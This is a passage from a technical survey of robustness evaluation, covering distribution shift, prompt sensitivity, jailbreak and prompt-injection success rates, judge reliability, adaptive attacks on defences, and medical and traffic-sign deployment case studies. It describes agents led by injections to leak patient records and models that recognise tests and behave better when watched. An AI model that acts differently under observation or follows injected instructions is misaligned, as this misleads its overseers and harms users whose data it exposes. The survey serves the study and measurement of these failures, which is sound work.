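D'Amour and colleagues call this problem *underspecification*. The training data and ordinary test do not determine which of several solutions a model learns, so models with equal test scores can behave differently under a stress test, even if they differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The problem also affects language models. McCoy and colleagues trained copies of BERT from different random starts and found similar scores on an ordinary test of reasoning about sentences, but widely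 different scores on a test designed to expose shortcuts. An assessment of one trained copy therefore may not hold for another, even if the developer uses the same code and data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, go further and show that a gain on old data can come with a loss on new data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, and repeated this with ten random starts. For nearly all the networks, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. The differences at the familiar hospitals were small, but the trade-off was obvious when they used a training method that pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features. With ordinary training methods, they also found the trade-off,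 to different degrees, on four of five other datasets.

Earlier studies could easily miss this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the trade-off disappeared, and the plot showed a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on the old data but different accuracy on the new data. Varying the training time does not produce a trade-off by itself, however. Miller and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10, and their models stayed on the line. The data must also contain a feature that improves predictions on the old distribution but makes them worse on the new one.

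Which model does better on new data can depend on the strength of the shift. In an invented example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. One model uses only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and gets 85% right everywhere.

| Test set | Pictures with the usual background | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
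| Old | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| New, mild shift | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| New, severe shift | 20% | 20% | 85% |

The model that is better on old data is also better on new data under the mild shift, but worse under the severe shift. The order reverses when fewer than 85% of the new pictures have the usual background.

The shortcut also raises the background model's score on the mild test in this example. Salaudeen and colleagues criticized existing benchmarks on these grounds in 2025, arguing that a benchmark may be unable to detect reliance on misleading features if accuracy on old and new data rises together. A strong correlation between the two accuracies is still useful to someone who expects only the kind of shift in the benchmark, but detecting shortcuts requires a test in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as cows on sand.

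Wrong labels can also make accuracy on old and new data negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features (details irrelevant to the task) can be enough to cause this. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cow as a camel. A model may rely on an accidental detail, such as a fence post, to reproduce that label. This does little harm while fence posts are rare, but it can cause many errors on a farm full of them. For simple linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error under shift and state which kinds of noise and nuisance features make that limit large. Developers with carefully checked labels need worry less about this mechanism, although shortcuts can still cause errors.

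These exceptions also limit a test that avoids the expense of labelling new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same one, so a tester can estimate the accuracy line from agreement alone. But two networks that share a shortcut will agree on the wrong answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, found that current methods fail on datasets where groups of images carry a strong misleading correlation. The methods worked much better on groups without one, where the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Unlabelled data are therefore least informative when models rely on shortcuts, which is when an assessor most needs a warning. A few hundred labelled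 examples from the new setting would be much safer.

### When nobody knows what the model has already seen

All these comparisons require an old distribution and a new one. For a model trained only on CIFAR-10, a photograph from another source is clearly new. But if a model was trained on billions of web pages and pictures, its training data may include similar photographs or the test images themselves, and outsiders usually cannot check.

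Hendrycks and colleagues faced this problem with their test set of renditions. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut one large network's error on the renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, a far bigger improvement than augmentation brought. But people post plenty of drawings and toys on Instagram, whereas the makers of ImageNet deliberately excluded drawings and paintings. The network may have become more robust, or the renditions may no longer have been a distribution shift for it. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet lowered its error by only 1.1 percentage points, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

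*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the same point about language models in general. A model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the user's goal or the form of the interaction changes.

Researchers have tried several ways to control for what a model has already seen in training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment that trains a small language model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain practically no typing errors, so the researchers can add errors to a chosen share of words and know that these errors are new to the model. This gives a clean measurement, but only for a toy model, because retraining a commercial chatbot from scratch for each test is impractical.

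*OODBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, instead uses scores from other models to determine which images count as shifted. All the models it covers do significantly worse on the harder shifted images than on ordinary ones. However, an image can get an unusual score because it is blurry or cluttered, even if the training data contained thousands like it, so the selection may measure difficulty more than novelty.

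Images chosen because one model misclassified them can be hard mainly for that model and weaker ones, as the earlier dataset ImageNet-A shows. It contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but among stronger models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

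Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, address shifts that testers can observe only in part. Suppose a company tests a model that sorts customer complaints, then launches it in a second country. It can count how many complaints there concern refunds and reweight its old test results to match. But customers there may also be more sarcastic, and reweighting does not correct for this because nobody has recorded sarcasm. Lin and colleagues calculate how bad the performance could be if the unrecorded differences had a given strength. This gives the company a range instead of a misleadingly exact figure, though someone still has to choose the strength or estimate it from labelled complaints from the second country.

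The company could also use those labelled complaints to measure the performance drop without knowing what was in the training data. If the model sorts 92% of complaints correctly in the first country and 84% in the second, the drop is eight percentage points whether or not the model was trained on web pages that included complaints from both. Knowing what was in the training data would help the company predict how well the model will work in a third country. If the model did well in the second country because its training data included thousands of similar complaints, the company has little reason to expect similar results in a country whose complaints were not in that data.

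## Robustness tests of language models and agents

A tester can check a model that sorts complaints into a few categories by comparing its answers with labels. When a language model writes a reply to a complaint, there is no single right answer to compare it with. An *agent*, a language model with access to tools such as email or a payment system, may also send the customer a refund.

Text has no agreed measure of distance. Adding "don't" to "refund the customer" reverses the meaning, whereas "give the buyer their money back" means much the same as the original but shares only one word with it. A tester therefore has to define the perturbation set another way, such as by listing permitted layouts or asking another model for paraphrases. The output is also usually random, because the model draws each word from a set of likely ones, and an attacker who fails can try again. Since no label covers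 every possible answer, a person or a program (the *judge*) has to decide whether each one is correct or harmful.

### Changing the wording of a prompt

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prompt's layout affects accuracy. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts differing only in details such as spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten layouts and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and one version of Meta's LLaMA-2 showed a difference of 76 points. Layout also affected rankings. When one of two LLaMA-2 models was at least two points better with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other was at least two points better with a different layout.

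These accuracies mostly came from comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted answers, not from reading what it wrote. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rigid scoring causes much of the measured sensitivity. They tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, with 12 prompt templates. When they compared probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second model marked the written answers. (They also give a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a slip for 1.7.) The same change in scoring raised the average rank correlation between templates, for four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92.

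When scores differ between prompt templates, the wording may affect whether the model answers correctly, or only whether the scoring recognises a correct answer. A tester can distinguish the two by saving the model's written answers to every template and having people mark them. If the rigid scores vary but the human marks don't, the scoring is at fault. Variation in the human marks as well would show that the wording affects the model's accuracy. A judge model can't settle this alone, because one that accepted nearly every answer would also show little variation.

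Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right with all 12 prompt templates or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, the answers were right with some templates and wrong with others, and this share rose to 48% on a set of very difficult science questions. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because a different template may correct as many answers as it makes wrong.

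Rigid scoring therefore explains most of the variation in these averages, but wording still matters to someone who asks a question only once. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reviews metrics that measure this effect directly by counting how many predictions change when a tester rewords the prompt. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), language models can write variations of a prompt but can't assess which will be most effective, so users can't rely on the model to choose the best wording.

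### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Tests of jailbreaks usually report an *attack success rate*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually the share of goals that the attacker reaches, not the share of attacks that succeed as the name suggests, and that the tester may allow many attempts at each goal.

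If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) observed this effect of repeated attempts with Llama 2, an old and small model. They sent it 50 harmful requests once each, with no jailbreak, and none of their three automated judges found a success. When they sent each request 100 times, one judge, a language model, found at least one success for half of the requests.

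Published comparisons of jailbreaks often allow each method a different number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which a new jailbreak scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, while an established one scored 31% with a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed 98% of the time in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. They also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

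Increasing the randomness of the output left the average success rate of a single attempt at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But it gave more requests a small chance of success instead of practically none, and a small chance per attempt becomes a large one over many attempts. A developer who tests with the randomness switched off, or tries each request only once, can miss this effect.

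The 63% figure also assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed in every situation. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of single attempts. One has a 1% chance of failing in every situation, and the other always fails in one situation out of 100 and never in the rest. After 100 attempts per situation, the attacker has broken the first agent in 63% of situations and the second in only 1%. Real systems lie in between. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as an unknown quantity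 with its own distribution. Without such a model, estimating the risk from 100 attempts requires making all 100.

If an attacker needs to succeed only once, it makes sense to count a request as broken when any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only when every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliably the attack works. Over ten attempts, an attack that works half the time scores 99.9% by the first rule and 0.1% by the second.

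### Who decides what counts as a success

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. It scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It scored 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, when a language model used a scoring guide to judge whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

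*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task identified 97% of the harmful answers, while three general language models identified 65%, 17% and 6%. The human majority considered about 45% of the answers harmful. Gao's figures imply that the classifier would report an attack success rate of about 53% and the weakest language model about 3%. The three language models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may do much better.

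The same classifier did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). It agreed with people on 90% of Gao's answers, but on a sample of answers to plain requests, half of them harmful, it agreed on only 45% for one model and 58% for another, when guessing would give 50%. The main reason is probably how the answers were chosen. Schwinn and colleagues had people label 6,642 answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals that any judge gets right. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 of these answers harmful.

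Their result therefore underestimates a judge's accuracy on all answers. But an attack that generates thousands of answers and keeps the ones a judge flags selects answers in much the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, the attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never does anything harmful.

Judge errors can also make equally safe systems look different. If a system's true rate of harmful answers is $\alpha$, the expected reported rate is

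$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. With the first system, it flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so it reports 46%. With the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%.

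Gao suggests correcting the share of answers a classifier flags as harmful by multiplying it by the classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This works only if the precision was measured on similar data. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flags about 16% of harmless answers. If a model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, the classifier would flag about 17% of its answers, and multiplying by Gao's precision of 0.835 would still give an estimate of 14%. A tester therefore needs human labels for a sample of answers from the system under test.

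Even perfect judges would disagree if they used different definitions of a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Nguyen and colleagues give vague, unconvincing answers a low score. The requests also vary. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, so a high success rate on that set partly reflects models answering reasonable questions.

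### Defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker inserts into a system's input to divert it from its intended task. The attacker may type it directly or hide it in something an agent will read, such as a web page (an *indirect* injection). Most developers of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search programs with little computing power.

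Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, as researchers had done earlier with defences for image classifiers. Their automated attacks propose a text, score how close it came to working, keep the best candidates and revise them. The results were similar across very different designs:

- Two defences add instructions or markers that remind the model of its real task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.
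- One model had extra training to ignore injected instructions. Its attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Of four filters that try to detect malicious text, three let more than 90% of adaptive attacks through and the fourth 71%.
- One defence runs the model a second time with a harmless task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it.

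The researchers checked the successes by hand, so judge errors can't account for these figures. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search program broke 69%. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people were competing with one program, but it does show that surviving an automated attack is weak evidence of robustness.

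Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and, when testing filters, access to the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial product might keep secret. A 95% success rate under those conditions refutes a claim of worst-case robustness, but it doesn't predict how many ordinary attacks will succeed. The researchers acknowledge that filters can still block unsophisticated attackers.

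### A public competition against agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports a larger competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for about $172,000 in prizes by attacking agents that were built on 22 leading models of the time and placed in 44 simulated jobs. A typical goal was to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute could review appeals.

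Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues' main figure is 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. They also report 100%, because every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour that the participants targeted. The 3.4% figure is closest to the chance that one attempt works, while the 100% figure is the one that matters to a company that cannot tolerate a single leak.

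Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. An agent that reads outside documents may therefore be much easier to attack than a chatbot. However, participants chose their own targets and methods, so other differences could contribute to the gap.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attack per behaviour, models failed on between 20% and 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks, most models failed on nearly all of them. These rates are higher than a new attacker should expect from untested attacks, because each attack had already worked on some model. But successful attacks often transferred between models, and an attacker can collect them too. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

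### Prompt-injection results in recent system cards

Developers now publish some of these rates in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The table gives figures for models from 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives those for the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives those for OpenAI's own tests.

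| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | – | 0% over 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |
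| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's attack model | 0.05% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% | – |

The two Gray Swan results at 15 attempts are the only fair comparison between developers here, and they favour Opus 5 by a factor of ten. They do not measure robustness at 100 attempts, so Opus 5's 2.0% is not comparable with Opus 4.5's 63%.

The 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the least informative figure in the table, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the same attacker used in the test. That attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The result shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but GPT-5.6 may do worse against other attackers, just as an image model trained on the blur in its test may do worse on other distortions.

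Results for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. In a public challenge described by Willison (2026), people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing an agent running Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. The agent had explicit rules against acting on instructions in emails. But attacks on the same model through a graphical interface succeeded in most cases within 200 attempts. A company therefore needs an attack success rate for its own tools and instructions, not just for the model.

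The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of independent attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.3%. That bound doesn't carry over to real attackers, because they don't choose their attacks at random.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It threatens external validity because a model that recognises tests may behave better during them than in actual use.

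To use invented figures, suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. It misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 2% of the others. Its misbehaviour rate will be about 0.5% in testing but about 1.9% in use.

Researchers can measure this ability by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also show the model a transcript and ask what it is. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

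A third method is a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six models and found an AUROC above 0.7 in every one, using the best layer of each. An AUROC of 0.7 means that, given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe ranks them correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models distinguish tests from real use better, following a power law. If that trend holds beyond the open models in the study, the problem will be worse for the largest commercial systems.

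None of these measurements establishes that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Test prompts are often tidier or more dramatic than real ones, so a probe could separate the two by style even if the model has no concept of a test. A model could also recognise a test and behave as usual. Recognition might also make behaviour worse, since a model that treats a scenario as fiction may do things that it would not do to a real customer.

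Experiments that alter a model's supposed awareness of being tested and then observe its behaviour give better evidence. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem manipulated test awareness inside reasoning models and reported differences in how far the models complied with requests. But changing a network's internal signals can affect more than its test awareness, so part of such an effect may have another cause. The size of the effect in leading commercial models, on the tests developers use to decide on a release, remains uncertain. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

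A tester can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, without access to the model's internals, by preparing two versions of each task. One keeps the usual signs of a test, such as invented company names and suspiciously convenient files, and the other replaces them with realistic material. If misbehaviour rises from one case in 1,000 to five in 1,000 with the realistic version, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the original test underestimated the rate of misbehaviour. If the rate stays the same, the tester learns less, because both versions may contain a clue that the tester overlooked.

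## What deployed systems show about earlier tests

The most direct way to check a pre-deployment test is to measure the system again once people are using it and compare the results. Hospitals supply some of the best-documented comparisons because they record what happens to each patient after the model makes its prediction.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

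The *area under the curve* (AUC), called AUROC in the previous section, is here the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 3, and three patients without it score 2, 4 and 5. The 8 is higher than all three of those scores, but the 3 is higher than only the 2. The model therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, and its AUC is about 0.67.

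*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

The two teams had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking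 in predictive power*, and one of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its definition. But a hospital buys an alert to learn of cases its doctors don't yet suspect, and Epic's test did not measure whether the model could do this. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

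Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had just switched to it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's figures, while the old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

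| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis rate | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

Even with a good AUC, a hospital still has to choose its own alert threshold and check how often its alerts are correct. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth has a higher AUC than Oregon, but its alerts are correct less often because sepsis is rarer among its patients.

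The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour in hospital and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases detects about 42% of all cases.

The AUC also depends on what researchers count. At Emory, it was 0.90 per visit but 0.76 when every 15-minute score counted separately as a prediction for the rest of the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a larger difference for the same model, 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The per-visit figure is appropriate for a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, but it overstates the model's performance if nurses have to respond to each score.

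### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from New York's Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. No hospital was using the network, so the Indiana result comes from a test at another site rather than from deployment.

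The higher figure was misleading. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pooling them raised the AUC because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would correctly order about 73% of the pairs made up of one image with pneumonia and one without, and would tie another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

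The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, so a network could use this shortcut. They then varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When the rates were equal at both hospitals, the pneumonia detector did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its pooled score rose and its Indiana score fell.

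Most of the apparent loss in Indiana therefore came from an inflated starting figure. But some losses between hospitals were real. The AUC of a network trained only at Mount Sinai dropped from 0.802 there to 0.717 at NIH. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would have shown the inflation before anyone collected data from Indiana.

### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thailand screens patients by photographing their eyes. Earlier studies had reported that algorithms grading such photographs detect over 90% of the cases that need a specialist. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2018) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme. The comparison included only photographs clear enough to grade.

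Google researchers then watched nurses use such a system in eleven clinics and interviewed them (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They studied how the clinics worked and did not report a second accuracy figure. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes the problems that arose, including poor lighting, photographs the system could not grade, slow internet connections and extra travel for patients.

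Unusable photographs can reduce the share of patients who get a correct answer well below the model's accuracy on gradable images. Suppose 1,000 patients are screened, 200 have unusable photographs, and the model is right about 95% of the rest. Only 760 patients, or 76%, get a correct answer. The share of unusable photographs also varies from place to place. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in Philadelphia, photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

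*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reported better results from a prospective study of 7,651 patients screened in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system remained accurate in daily use, with 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a precaution. The programme still had to refer 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

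### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Many cars use a camera and a machine-learning model to recognise traffic signs. Researchers have repeatedly shown that stickers can hide a sign from such a model, but they have mostly attacked academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four commercial cars. They used transfer attacks, designing the stickers on substitute models and then driving each car past the altered sign.

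Of the 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign tested, two worked. Both succeeded in all three runs, against the stop-sign detector of the same car. The other 28 failed in every run.

| Attack | Success against other academic models, original papers | Combinations that worked on cars | Success with full access to the model | Same, allowing for sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
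| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attacks' average success rate was 51.6% in the original papers but 6.67% on the four cars, so the earlier figure greatly overstated the risk to these cars as a group. It understated the risk to one of them, because one version of RP2 kept that car from detecting the stop sign on every run, even though RP2 had transferred worst between academic models. FTE, which had transferred best between those models, failed on all four cars.

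Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the difference arises because the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. If a car needs to detect a sign only once, a sticker that hides the sign has to prevent detection throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

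Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, and let $f$ be the chance that an attack succeeds in each. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

$$\text{hiding a sign: } f^m, \qquad \text{faking a sign: } 1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f$ = 0.5 and five stretches, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. A test that averages over all the camera frames would give 50% for both. The last column of the table applies a version of this formula to attacks on academic models. SIB's calculated success rate is 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for faking one, although hiding had looked more effective in the frame-by-frame averages. Such averages can understate the risk of a phantom stop sign, which could make a car brake suddenly. The researchers did not try fake signs on the commercial cars.

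Memory cannot be the whole explanation. No attack worked on the one car that did not remember signs, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. The stickers may have transferred poorly to unfamiliar models. The formula probably also exaggerates the effect of memory, because a sticker that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 18 metres too.

The road tests used only three runs per combination, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs in about 5% of such tests. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted all sales from five brands after testing only one model from each of four. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), another team had fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. A published attack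 still needs to be tested on a particular car to find out whether it works there.

### Language-model tests built from user conversations

OpenAI simulates a model's release by having the new model answer messages sent to its predecessor. This also provides a comparison between test and use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

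OpenAI compared the simulation's forecasts with a test it already used, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing test did so in 7, about as often as chance. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, although some errors, such as the one for calculator hacking, were much larger.

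Ordinary messages are useful in tests because they resemble the ones the next model will receive. They also make a test harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

The same automated graders measured both the forecast and the outcome, so the agreement between the two does not show that the graders were accurate. If a grader misses half of all deceptive answers in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will match the outcome, but both will be half the true rate. People would need to check a sample of the answers to detect this error.

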